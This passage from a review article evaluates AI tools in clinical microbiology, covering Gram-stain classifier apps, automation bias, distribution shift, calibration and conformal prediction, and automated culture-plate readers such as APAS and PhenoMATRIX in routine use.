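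*Gram staining decipherment using an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone-based application* (Yamamoto, Ohji and colleagues, 2026) describes a preparatory test on urine in which specialists did equally well using a microscope, three images or a single image. The test excluded mixed samples, where searching several fields of view should help most.

### Whether the app would help at night

Most Japanese hospitals have no specialist to read slides at night. *Comparison of Gram stain interpretation accuracy* cites a survey in which only 38% of hospitals could report Gram stain results around the clock. In the pilot study, staff without specialist training read 60.2% of aerobic and 61.5% of anaerobic images correctly. The team argues that an app with an accuracy of about 75% could therefore be useful at night and on holidays.

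The argument is right to compare the app's answer with the alternative, meaning what would have happened without the app, because that difference is what matters to a patient. But the alternative varies between hospitals.

If a non-specialist would otherwise read the slide, the app is probably an improvement. The pilot data are unpublished, so it is unclear which images the non-specialists read. If they read the pilot images, the app scored 35 points higher than they did. If their images were as hard as the trial's, the app scored about 15 points higher.

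The app could bring treatment forward by hours in a hospital that would otherwise report nothing until morning, but it could also mislead a doctor who would have waited. In the US records described earlier, 5.6% of patients with Gram-negative rods in their blood, or 56 in 1,000, did not get an effective drug early. The app recognised 64% of the rods in aerobic bottles, so it could help about 36 of those 56. But it may have labelled up to 3 of the 144 images of rods as Gram-positive cocci. At that rate, up to 20 of the other 944 patients, who were already on an effective drug, would get a report that might lead their doctor to stop it. Most of that danger would disappear if doctors used the night result only to add drugs, and waited for a specialist to read the slide before deciding whether to stop one.

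As a safeguard, the team proposes holding back "mixed" and "none" answers until a specialist has checked them. In the trial, this would have left 278 of the 378 aerobic answers to be released without review, and 92% of those were correct.

A hospital that can photograph a slide can also send the photograph to a specialist at home. The specialists in the trial read photographs taken at another hospital and got more than 90% right. Keeping a specialist on call costs money and disrupts the specialist's sleep, but where a hospital can arrange it, the app has to do better than this.

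Someone also has to make the smear, stain it and find a good field. The two Japanese trials cite the same survey but describe the problem differently. According to the blood trial, most hospitals have night staff who can do the staining but are not trusted to interpret the result. The urine trial reports that 62% of hospitals have nobody who can stain urine after hours, which an app cannot solve. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the urine app on samples prepared by non-specialists, who are the most likely to use it at night.

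### The urine trial

Some doctors stain fresh urine to choose an antibiotic before the culture is ready. *Accuracy of classification of urinary Gram-stain findings by a computer-aided diagnosis app* (2025) tested the app on such slides from the same two hospitals. The team, which again included CarbGeM staff, compared the app with 20 specialists on 306 images, using the same 5-point non-inferiority margin. The app got 87.9% right and the specialists 83.0%. The interval for the app's lead was 0.6 to 8.4 points, so the app was non-inferior and probably somewhat better.

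The table compares sensitivity in the two trials, after correcting the rows that seem to be swapped.

| True class | App, urine | Specialists, urine | App, aerobic blood | Specialists, aerobic blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative rods | 96.0% | 95.8% | 63.9% | 92.9% |
| Gram-positive cocci | 91.1% | 85.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Gram-positive rods | 66.7% | 45.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Gram-negative cocci | 61.1% | 35.0% | 0% | 58.3% |
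| Yeasts | 94.4% | 85.6% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Mixed | 44.4% | 50.0% | 100% | 91.7% |
| No bacteria | 100% | 96.7% | 61.1% | 96.7% |

The app's lower sensitivity for Gram-negative rods in blood lowered its overall score most because these rods were the largest class in both trials. The urine trial did not include *Haemophilus* or *Campylobacter*, which the app missed most often in blood. It also excluded samples whose slide and culture clearly disagreed, such as those with purple rods on the slide but *E. coli* in the culture. The blood trial had no such rule, so it could include slides with misleading staining. Urine may also leave less pink material in the background of the slide than blood broth does.

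The specialists were less accurate with urine, which made them easier for the app to outperform. More than half of the app's 4.9-point lead came from Gram-positive rods and Gram-negative cocci, which together made up 12% of the images. The Gram-positive rods were all *Corynebacterium*, which accounted for about 6% of the test set but under 1% of eligible samples. Most urinary infections involve Gram-negative rods, which the app and the specialists identified with almost equal accuracy.

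In the follow-up by Yamamoto and colleagues, the app scored 92% and the specialists 85% on 153 photographs from Kobe with the usual stain. But on 51 iPhone photographs from Tokyo, the specialists scored 79% and the app 75%, a small difference that could be due to chance.

Software has a clearer advantage in some other kinds of microscopy. Kirby and Arnaout (2025), in *What's not to learn?*, discuss a convolutional network that detects parasites in wet smears more accurately than a group of highly trained technologists. ARUP Laboratories developed the network with Techcyte. Kirby and Arnaout attribute its success to a large training set collected from around the world.

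### General-purpose AI models

A hospital without specialised software could upload a photograph of a slide to a general-purpose AI model, such as those used in chatbots. There is little evidence on how well this works for Gram stains. Furui Ebisawa and colleagues cite a 2024 test of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in which the models had trouble detecting *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, a Gram-negative coccus. Newer models have replaced both, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

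Researchers have tested later models mostly on other laboratory images. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used images of blood smears, urine sediment and parasites from tests that laboratories use to check their staff. *Performance of 3 large language models in detecting urinary formed elements* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek on urine microscopy. GPT-4o and Gemini recognised every image of bacteria, but detecting bacteria is much easier than naming their colour and arrangement.

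A model's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues found in *Illusion of competence* that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave confident but inaccurate explanations of blood and cervical cell images.

Results like these go out of date quickly. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) reports that scores on that examination rose from 45% for a model released in November 2023 to 70% for one released in March 2025, and newer models did better still. But a higher score does not always mean better image reading. GPT-5.1 did not do significantly better when given the images than when given only the text of the questions. In contrast, *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* (Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) found that images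 were an important reason for the leading models' high scores on Japan's examination for laboratory technicians.

Examination questions usually include a well-chosen image and some helpful text, whereas a technician working at night may have only a blurred photograph of a badly stained smear. To find out whether a current model can read such a photograph, researchers would need to repeat the Japanese trials with that model, preferably using the mix of slides found in routine laboratory work.

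### Whether a person would catch the software's mistakes

Specialists can correct fewer of the software's mistakes if they misread the same images, and the Japanese trials allow an estimate of how often this happens. In the urine trial, matching each specialist's reading of an image with the app's answer gives 3,060 pairs. The app was wrong in 370 pairs, and the specialist was also wrong in 255 of those 370 (69%). If the errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 17%. Some of these images may have shown no bacteria even though the culture grew some.

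The errors overlapped less for blood. The published agreement statistic implies that a specialist also misread about 20% of the aerobic images that the app misread, so a specialist working independently would have corrected the rest.

A reader who has seen the software's answer is no longer working independently. Smith and colleagues hid the software's answer from their six laboratory scientists, so their study shows how well people can read the scanner's images but not how they would respond to a wrong suggestion. In the 2024 study by Walter's team, staff reviewed the software's answers, but the results do not separate the mistakes they corrected from the ones they accepted. No Gram-stain experiment appears to have given readers deliberately wrong suggestions, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

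*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

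*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Pathologists were much less easily misled in an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved the estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned correct initial judgements in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports a rate of about 7%, and less reliance on the AI among experienced professionals. Making their own judgement before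 receiving the AI advice may have protected the pathologists, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The difference between these rates would matter in a laboratory. In the blood trial, specialists were right and the app wrong in about 20% of aerobic readings, while the app was right and specialists wrong in 3.5%. If specialists gave up 7% of the correct readings that the app disagreed with, they would add 1.4 errors per 100 images, and the app's correct answers could prevent up to 3.5. If they gave up 75%, as the inexperienced mammogram readers did, they would add about 15 errors and do far better to read the slides without the app.

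*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that AI assistance could lead pathologists to miss cancers, and identified young pathologists as the most vulnerable. It suggested showing users how confident the software is, which could be informative for the urine app. On Kobe's images, Yamamoto and colleagues found that the app was right 98% of the time when its confidence was in the upper half, and 66% of the time when it was in the lowest quarter.

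Software can also point out objects for a person to judge, without proposing an answer for the whole slide. *AI-supported versus manual microscopy of Kato-Katz smears* (2025) tested this on stool smears examined for parasitic worm eggs. The software showed an expert the objects it had rejected with only moderate confidence, and the expert reclassified some of them as eggs. Together they detected more infections than the software alone or a person at a microscope. Nearly all the infections were light, so much of the task was searching the smear thoroughly, as it is with sparse bacteria.

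A second study, *Evaluation of the AiDx Assist device for automated detection of Schistosoma eggs* (2025), suggests that the benefit depends on the specimen. Of 375 stool samples from Nigeria, 25.9% tested positive with the device alone, 44.8% with the device and a person's help, and 38.4% with ordinary microscopy. Some of the extra positives found with a person's help could be false. In 398 urine samples tested for a related parasite, the three methods gave almost the same share of positives, between 63% and 65%.

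## How classifiers behave on unfamiliar slides and species

The images used to train a classifier reflect who stained the slides, which reagents they used, and what equipment they photographed them with. Slides from another laboratory may differ from all of the training images even if they look ordinary to a technician. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. When they create one on purpose, accuracy usually falls, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes almost to the level of guessing, but the classifier's stated confidence can stay high.

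### Where the differences come from

Laboratories buy different stains and leave them on for different times, which changes the colours on the slide. *Comparison of Gram stain interpretation accuracy* points out that even people using the same method differ in how they fix and stain a specimen, and suggests that automated staining could reduce the variation. Thick smears hold more dye in the background and are harder to bring into focus.

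Blood culture bottles can leave resin or charcoal grains on a slide, and a program trained only on slides without them has had no examples showing that the grains are not bacteria. Microscopes also differ in magnification and lighting, and cameras in resolution, colour balance and compression.

Patient populations also differ. *AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Trichomonas vaginalis from Routine Gram-Stained Vaginal Smears* covers mostly women whose doctors suspected an infection, and its authors warn that precision may change where the parasite is more or less common. If the only change is how common the parasite is, the odds formula given earlier can correct the probabilities.

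Developers can also create a shift by training only on samples that tested positive. Kogachi, Lalitha and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in 1,970 photographs of infected corneas from an Indian eye hospital, in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Detect no Morphological Differences*. Their networks could not tell ulcers with positive laboratory tests from the others, so training on positives alone may do little harm with such photographs. Slides are different because a slide from a negative sample may show no organisms.

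### A different stain, camera or microscope

Yamamoto and colleagues, who include CarbGeM staff, deliberately tested the urine app under different conditions. In Kobe, the app classified 91% of images correctly with the stain used in training and 86% with another version of the Gram stain. It recognised every image of Gram-negative cocci with the training stain and 3% with the other. But those images came from three samples prepared from a laboratory strain. In Tokyo, the app recognised about 1% of such images even with the training stain, so the perfect result in Kobe was probably peculiar to those samples.

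The Tokyo staff photographed their samples with four phones and a microscope camera. The app was most accurate with the microscope camera (84%) and least accurate with the worst phone (76%), even though its developers had trained it on iPhone images. Specialists also did better with the microscope camera (85%) than with the phones (75% to 79%), so some of the app's loss of accuracy on phone images comes from their poorer quality.

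The app's accuracy differed more between the two hospitals than between most of the cameras. On iPhone images with the usual stain, it classified 91% correctly in Kobe and 81% in Tokyo. The team suspects that a measuring scale visible in the Tokyo photographs lowered accuracy there. The microscopes, iPhone models and samples also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the scale caused.

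Training on local images can help. McMahon and colleagues report that a network trained on Mannheim's own images got 95% of the Mannheim test right, while their own program, trained only on Dartmouth slides, got 90%.

A laboratory may not need many local images to adapt a classifier. Bhattacharya, Wasit and colleagues (*Enhancing AI microscopy for foodborne bacterial classification using adversarial domain adaptation*, 2025) trained a network to distinguish six foodborne bacteria in images of tiny colonies on agar, taken at 60× magnification after three hours' growth. They then changed the microscope settings and the growth time.

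| New condition | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 20× magnification | 34% | 89% |
| 20× magnification, five hours' growth | 40% | 83% |
| Ordinary lighting instead of phase contrast | 43% | 73% |

Guessing would be correct 17% of the time. To adapt the network, the team added up to five labelled images per species from the new condition. They also trained a second network to predict which condition an image came from, and adjusted the first network to make that prediction harder, which favours features that the conditions share. The test sets had only 60 to 90 images, so the gains are approximate. A laboratory can adapt a network this way only if it knows that something has changed.

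Malaria software gives the most extreme example. Igwezeke, Ugwuishiwu and colleagues (2026), in *MORPHA*, trained a network on single blood cells cropped from thin smears, where the cells lie in one layer. They then tested it on phone photographs of whole microscope fields from Uganda, mostly of thick smears, in which the blood is piled up. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity),

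which is high only when both precision and sensitivity are high. It fell from 0.97 to 0.58. A related program that marks parasites with boxes drew 375 boxes on the new images, and only two matched any of the 14,409 boxes that people had drawn.

Moving from images of one cell to images of a whole field of view is a much bigger change than moving Gram stain software between hospitals, but smaller changes can still matter. *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis* (2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by more than 20% at other clinical sites.

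### Familiar species in unfamiliar mixtures

A classifier can also fail when the microscope and the species are familiar but the combination of species is new. Baranwal, Hasan and Vyas (2026) tested this in *PHOEBI* with about 120,000 images of six rod-shaped species, alone and mixed in 40 combinations. They grew each species separately before mixing and photographed all the samples with one microscope. The images are phase-contrast images of these cultures, not patient slides. Phase contrast shows live, unstained cells by turning differences in how they delay light into differences in brightness.

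The task was to list every species in an image. The team kept nine combinations of species out of training, although each species still appeared there in other combinations. Standard networks reached F1 scores of 0.97 to 1.00 on new images of familiar combinations, but only 0.44 to 0.61 on the nine new ones. Always listing all six species would have scored 0.65 on the new combinations, because many of them contained several species. The networks again lost much of their accuracy when the team repeated the test with four species from a separate batch of cultures.

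The team thinks the networks learned to recognise whole mixtures instead of individual species. The networks may also have learned incidental features of each preparation, since the familiar test images came from the same combinations as the training images. Either way, a near-perfect score on familiar mixtures did not predict performance on new ones.

Baranwal and colleagues also built three decoders, small programs that turn a network's description of an image into a list of species, and report that their scores do not drop sharply on new mixtures. The decoders scored 0.64 to 0.68 on new mixtures, but they had scored only 0.58 to 0.69 on familiar ones. In one round of testing, the best decoder listed all six species for 56% of the new images. Its score held steady largely because it rarely ruled out a species, so it would be of little use to a doctor choosing an antibiotic.

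### Organisms missing from the list

A classifier that can only choose from a fixed list will give a listed answer even for an organism missing from its training images, and some of the missing organisms are dangerous. McMahon and colleagues left out the Gram-negative cocci, which include the meningococcus, a bacterium that can kill within hours. Programs that name species leave out more organisms. Few developers have slides of *Brucella* or the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, because these infections are rare in most countries and the cultures are dangerous to handle. If a program mistakes one of these bacteria for a harmless species, the patient and laboratory staff face the same risks as they did with the misread *Brucella* slide from Dhahran.

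Classifiers used in malaria programs can also encounter unfamiliar species. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used images of a single malaria species from one institution, and notes that several species often circulate together in sub-Saharan Africa.

The simplest safeguard is to reject any answer with a low score. Balytskyi, Kalashnyk and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Open-World Bacterial Raman Spectra Identification by Feature Regularization*, tested it on bacteria and yeasts identified by how they scatter laser light, not from images. They left ten classes out of training, including MRSA, pneumococci and *Salmonella*. Depending on the cut-off, the network could accept nearly 100% of these unknown samples as listed organisms. The team greatly reduced these errors by training the network to give no strong answer for extra "background" organisms. This worked badly when the background organisms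 were too similar to the listed ones.

To test ways of detecting unknown species, Baranwal and colleagues left out one species at a time. One method reconstructed each image's features from those of the known species, on the theory that an unknown species would fit badly. It did slightly worse than chance. When the missing species was *Klebsiella aerogenes*, its images usually fitted better than those of the known species.

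Measuring how far an image lay from its nearest neighbours in the training data worked better. When an image with the unknown species was paired with an image without it, the one with the unknown species got the higher distance score about 70% of the time (chance would be 50%). But to catch 95% of the images with an unknown species, the program would also have to flag 75% of the others.

If software for blood slides performed the same way, and 93 of every 1,000 bottles contained fungi or a mixture, as in Pavia, it would flag about 88 of those 93 and 680 of the other 907. A person would have to read 768 slides, and five of the remaining 232 would still contain something the list did not cover.

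### What a confidence score means

The referral rule given earlier needs the probability that an answer is right. Most networks provide a softmax score instead. The last layer gives each class a raw score *l*, and the softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*S*(*c*) = exp(*l*(*c*)) ÷ Σₖ exp(*l*(*k*)).

A softmax score depends only on the differences between the classes' raw scores. Suppose a classifier gives five classes raw scores of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 0 for one slide. The top class gets a softmax score of 91%. If a yeast that belongs to none of the classes gets raw scores of −5, −8, −9, −9 and −10, every class fits much worse, but the differences are the same, so the top class again gets 91%. Softmax only compares the listed classes with one another, so a high score doesn't show that any of them is correct.

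Softmax scores can be misleading for listed organisms too. Training keeps pushing a network's score for the right class towards 100%, even after the network classifies every training slide correctly. Its scores can then be higher than its accuracy on new slides justifies.

A program is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. The next table shows this calculation for 100 invented slides.

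| Confidence band | Slides | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–80% | 20 | 70% | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80–95% | 30 | 90% | 24 | 80% | 10 points |
| 95–100% | 50 | 98% | 46 | 92% | 6 points |

ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 percentage points.

A program can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If 98% of bottles contain bacteria, a program that reports "bacteria, 98% confident" for every bottle has an ECE of zero but never identifies a bottle without bacteria. Because ECE is averaged over all samples, it can also hide a large calibration error in a rare class.

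A classifier's confidence scores may be well calibrated at one hospital but not at another. The urine app computes its confidence with a method designed to express uncertainty, and Yamamoto and colleagues report how often the app was right at each confidence level.

| Confidence | Right, Kobe | Right, Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter (up to 81% in Kobe, 76% in Tokyo) | 66% | 69% |
| Next quarter (up to 85% in Kobe, 84% in Tokyo) | 92% | 73% |
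| Upper half | 98% | 90% |

An answer with about 83% confidence falls in the middle row for both hospitals. Such answers were right more often than the app's confidence scores indicated in Kobe, and less often in Tokyo. If a laboratory released only answers from the upper half, about 2% of them would be wrong in Kobe and 10% in Tokyo.

Igwezeke and colleagues found that the malaria network's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 2 percentage points on thin-smear cells to 48 on the unfamiliar Ugandan photographs. Its average confidence on the photographs was still 94.7%, so if it was overconfident in every confidence band, it was right only about 46% of the time.

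Training methods that discourage extreme confidence helped. One, label smoothing, sets the target for the right class slightly below 100%. It cut the ECE on the Ugandan images to 20 points but raised it to about 4 points on familiar images. Another method had the lowest ECE on familiar images, 0.3 points, but 25 points on the unfamiliar ones. The team ran each method only once, so the ranking is uncertain, but good calibration on familiar images did not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

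Baranwal and colleagues found that none of their three decoders was well calibrated on new mixtures. One was overconfident about the easier species. Another scored all images so similarly that its scores were of little use for telling which species were present. The third was the best calibrated for most species but failed on one slender, rod-shaped species that resembles two others.

### What the safeguards guarantee

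*From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions* (2026) recommends that Gram stain software for intensive care report a calibrated probability, a score for specimen quality, and a warning when a slide is too poor or too mixed to trust. Developers can produce these outputs in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption about the slides.

Recalibration adjusts the scores using a separate set of labelled slides. A common version divides every raw score by the same number. Dividing the scores in the earlier example by 2 lowers the top class from 91% to 63%. The order of the classes does not change, so recalibration does not correct wrong answers. With enough slides, it makes stated confidence match accuracy on average for similar slides. It assumes that a given score means the same thing on new slides as it did on the recalibration set. This assumption fails for the urine app. An adjustment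 based on Kobe's results would raise scores near 83% to about 92%, but answers with those scores were right only 73% of the time in Tokyo.

Out-of-distribution detection methods, such as the nearest-neighbour method, flag images that differ from the training data. A laboratory can set the threshold so that, for example, 5% of familiar slides trigger a false alarm, and that rate should hold as long as the familiar slides stay the same. There is no guarantee of what share of unfamiliar slides a method will catch, because that depends on how they differ. *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar measure for tissue slides, which compares a network's internal description of new data with that of its training data. A laboratory could use this measure to find out whether a program will handle images from a new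 scanner badly before any patient depends on the result.

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible classes instead of one answer, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. Suppose a laboratory has 99 labelled slides that were not used in training and wants a 95% guarantee. It records the score the classifier gave to the correct class on each slide, ranks these scores from highest to lowest and takes the 95th as a cut-off. For a new slide, the classifier lists every class whose score is at least the cut-off. The list then has at least a 95% chance of including the right class however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier produces longer lists.

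If a classifier lists "cocci in clusters or cocci in chains" as the possible classes, the doctor can still tell that the bacteria are Gram-positive. A list with both Gram-positive and Gram-negative classes is a good reason for referral.

The guarantee requires the new slide to come from the same source as the 99 slides, so that its position among them is random. A new stain or an organism the classifier has no class for breaks that assumption. If 9.3% of slides contain such an organism and the method reaches its guaranteed 95% on the rest, the list includes the right answer for only 0.95 × 0.907, or 86%, of all slides.

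Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all slides. It can hold even if the program omits the right class for every slide of Gram-positive rods, as long as those are no more than 5% of slides. A laboratory can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each class, but then it needs enough slides of each. The 37 slides of Gram-positive rods at Dartmouth could support a guarantee of at most 37/38, or 97.4%. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 slides of that class.

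### Testing whether a perfect score reflects learning

A network can score well by memorising a few strains or patients. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, propose a test for this. The evaluator shuffles the labels between whole strains or patients, so that all images from one strain still share a label, then retrains and retests the program. After many shuffles, the evaluator calculates

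*p* = shuffles with accuracy at least as high as with the true labels ÷ all shuffles.

According to the paper, a trustworthy model should fail when the labels are shuffled. If a model does about as well as before, its original score may reflect overfitting, leakage or some irrelevant feature of the images.

To demonstrate the problem, the team put handwritten digits from 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in another, a division with no visual meaning. A network still sorted 98.5% of the images correctly, because it could learn each digit and its group. It did about as well with most other groupings, so *p* was above 0.9.

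They also tested phase images of unstained bacteria from ten strains, three Gram-positive and seven Gram-negative. The network identified the Gram type with 76% accuracy, but about a third of the arbitrary groupings gave results at least as good (*p* = 0.34). It distinguished *Acinetobacter baumannii* from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 77% accuracy (*p* = 0.048), which the team regards as weak evidence of a real signal.

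There may be a real difference for a classifier to learn even when *p* is high, especially when few strains are tested. One test on light-scattering data used only two strains of MRSA and three of ordinary *S. aureus*. Those labels can be assigned to the five strains in ten ways, so *p* could not have been lower than 0.1 even with a perfect classifier.

A classifier can get a low *p* in a label-shuffling test by learning something other than the appearance of the bacteria. If a laboratory had scanned all its Gram-negative slides on one machine and all its Gram-positive slides on another, the network could learn to recognise the machine. Shuffling the labels would break the link between machine and label, so the network would still perform better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. Detecting this kind of shortcut requires slides from another source.

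### Damaged and manipulated images

Baranwal and colleagues simulated accidental damage to their bacterial images. Changes in lighting lowered the three decoders' F1 scores by at most about 2 points (on a scale of 100), because the software corrects uneven brightness before it analyses an image. Without that correction, darkening towards the edges lowered one decoder's score by nearly 14 points.

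Other kinds of image damage were more serious. At the worst level tested, blur lowered performance by 1 to 8 points, camera noise by 12 to 35, and JPEG compression by 5 to 33. Compression can easily happen by accident, since a phone or messaging service may apply it without telling the user. *Comparison of Gram stain interpretation accuracy* suggests adding an automatic check of image quality and including some flawed images in the training data.

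An attacker can also deliberately cause errors by using a network's responses to calculate changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but large enough to change the classification. The *PHOEBI* tests did not include such attacks, so they do not show how well bacterial classifiers would resist them.

The threat from deliberately altered images is probably small for most laboratories. An attacker would have to change the image between the camera and the classifier, and someone with that access could often change the written report instead. An app that sends photographs to a remote server, as the urine app does, gives an attacker more opportunities to do this. But few people stand to gain from falsifying a Gram stain, while a blurred photograph or a new batch of stain can affect any laboratory during routine work.

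## Culture-plate readers in routine use

Some hospitals already let software report culture plates without a person looking at them, but only when the result is negative. This task is easier than reading a slide. One automated line can streak, incubate and photograph every plate in the same way, so the images vary less. The software also needs to decide only whether anything has grown that a person should look at, not which organism it is.

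Most of the evidence comes from urine cultures and from swabs that hospitals use to screen patients for resistant bacteria. Both produce many plates with nothing of interest on them.

### How the machines photograph and sort plates

APAS Independence, made by Clever Culture Systems, is a stand-alone machine. Staff load it with plates they have incubated as usual, and it processes about 200 an hour. It photographs each plate lit from above and below, and its software estimates the number of colonies. Brenton, Waters and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical evaluation of the APAS® Independence*, describe four categories for urine: "no growth", "doubtful" (about 1,000 bacteria per millilitre), "review" (about 10,000) and "probable" (100,000 or more). The machine sorts the plates into separate stacks. A laboratory can also link the machine to the patient's other results, so that a plate with little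 growth still goes to a microbiologist if the urine held many white cells.

PhenoMATRIX is software for WASPLab, an automated line from the Italian company Copan that incubates plates and photographs them at set times. The software detects growth, estimates the number of colonies and separates them by colour and shape. It then applies rules that each laboratory writes to these findings and patient information, and puts the image into a digital folder with a suggested result. One folder might hold every urine plate with fewer than ten colonies. A technologist looks through the folder and confirms or changes each result while the plates stay in the incubator.

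PhenoMATRIX PLUS removes the technologist from this process for negative plates. Copan advertises that it can discard them "without technical validation".

### How automatic release works

Geneva University Hospitals use PLUS to screen for MRSA. Cherkaoui, Renzi and Schrenzel (2023), in *Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX and PhenoMATRIX PLUS for the screening of MRSA*, describe what happens to a swab from the nose or groin:

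1. A machine streaks the swab on agar that turns MRSA colonies green, and WASPLab photographs the plate at the start and after 18 hours.
2. PhenoMATRIX classifies the image. If it finds suspicious colonies, the plate waits for a technologist, and PCR checks whether they are MRSA.
3. If it finds none, PLUS sends a negative result to the laboratory's computer system.
4. A second program, Valab, validates the result and updates the patient's record.
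5. WASPLab drops the plate into the waste, usually within an hour.

Valab replaces the technologist's signature. It acts on the result PLUS sends, and the Geneva team does not describe it as examining the image, so it probably cannot catch a colony that the first program missed.

PLUS saves the most time at night because it releases negative results as soon as the image is ready. In Geneva, 73% of MRSA images were ready between 1 and 8 a.m., but the laboratory opened at 7:30. When technologists released the results, most patients' results came one to five hours after the image was ready. PLUS does not release positive results because many of them are wrong. In the Geneva trial, 67 of the 112 swabs it flagged had no MRSA.

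How much the software may do alone depends on the product and the country. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared PhenoMATRIX for use by trained staff who evaluate every image. With APAS, a microbiologist has to review only the urine plates on which the machine detects growth. Copan advertises automatic release on its *PhenoMATRIX®* page for US customers but notes that availability varies by country. The laboratory manual of University Health Network/Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto describes PhenoMATRIX as a way to group plates for review, with no automatic release.

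### Evaluations on urine cultures

Brenton's team tested APAS at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne. Two of the four authors worked for the companies behind the machine. APAS and then microbiologists read the same 881 urine plates, usually within an hour of each other, and the microbiologists did not know the machine's results. They found significant growth, defined as at least 10,000 bacteria per millilitre, on 449 plates. APAS reported significant growth on 423 of those, a sensitivity of 0.942, and on 90 of the other 432.

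Of the 26 plates that APAS missed, 24 grew skin or genital bacteria just above the cut-off, and the laboratory reported them as contaminated anyway. The other two grew streptococci so slowly that they showed only a haze after 18 hours. One of the two urine samples had a raised white cell count, so APAS would have sent its plate to a person if it had been linked to the patient's other results. Brenton and colleagues argue that a fully connected APAS would have misreported only one clinically significant case, giving it a sensitivity of 0.998.

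That figure is optimistic. The team had not connected the machine to the laboratory's computer system, so they did not test the safeguard. The calculation also covers only plates on which APAS and the microbiologists disagreed, so a plate counts as a success if both miss the same colonies.

To look for such shared errors, the team had a panel re-examine the plates on which the two had disagreed and a sample of those on which they had agreed. The estimated sensitivity fell to 0.919, while the estimated share of non-significant plates that APAS got right rose from 0.792 to 0.877. The usual practice of re-examining only the disagreements raised both figures.

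The microbiologists' readings were also an imperfect reference standard. Three microbiologists independently estimated growth from photographs of 480 plates, and their readings matched the group's consensus 88.6% of the time. The consensus was the median of the three readings, so each reader's own answer helped set it, which inflates this figure. On blood agar, all three agreed on only 69.6% of plates. The photographs may have made the task harder, since dust and flecks in the agar can look like colonies.

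Chiu, Kuo and colleagues (2022) tested the APAS Independence plate reader on 1,519 urine samples at the University of California San Diego (*Comparison of the APAS Independence Automated Plate Reader System*). They spread each sample on two sets of plates. Staff read one set in the usual way, and APAS sorted the other. The reported growth differed for 74 samples (4.9%), and the team considered two of these differences clinically important. In one, staff reported mixed harmless bacteria, while the APAS set led to a report of *Proteus mirabilis*, a common cause of urinary infection. In the other, staff found *E. coli*, but the plate that APAS read had fewer than ten colonies.

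Two plates from one sample can grow different colonies, so reading errors do not explain all of the differences in results between the two sets of plates. The antibiotic tests, which APAS does not perform, give an idea of this background variation. Their results disagreed in 2.7% of 7,945 comparisons.

Staff also identified different organisms from the two sets in 56 samples (3.7%). In about three quarters of those, the extra organism came from the APAS set. Chiu and colleagues suspect that staff examined a plate more carefully once the machine had flagged it. Staff could also examine a plate less carefully once the machine has classified it as negative. Sorting took 17 seconds per plate with APAS and 42 without it. A technician checked every plate after the machine had sorted it, so the study did not test automatic release.

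In Alberta, van der Walt, Naidu and colleagues independently tested a competing program on 1,251 urine cultures from a single day (*Evaluation of the BD urine culture application*, 2026). Two technologists read each image without knowing the software's result, and a third settled their disagreements. With a limit of fewer than ten colonies, 382 cultures (30.5%) would have been eligible for automatic release. Nine of those (2.4%) had more growth than the software had detected. In eight, the growth was very fine, and the team thought it was probably harmless genital bacteria. They judged this from the colonies' appearance because the laboratory no longer had the plates to test.

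The technologists overlooked growth too. The team reviewed disagreements at a higher cut-off of 100 colonies and attributed 59 to the person reading the plate. Of those 59, 37 involved readily visible colonies.

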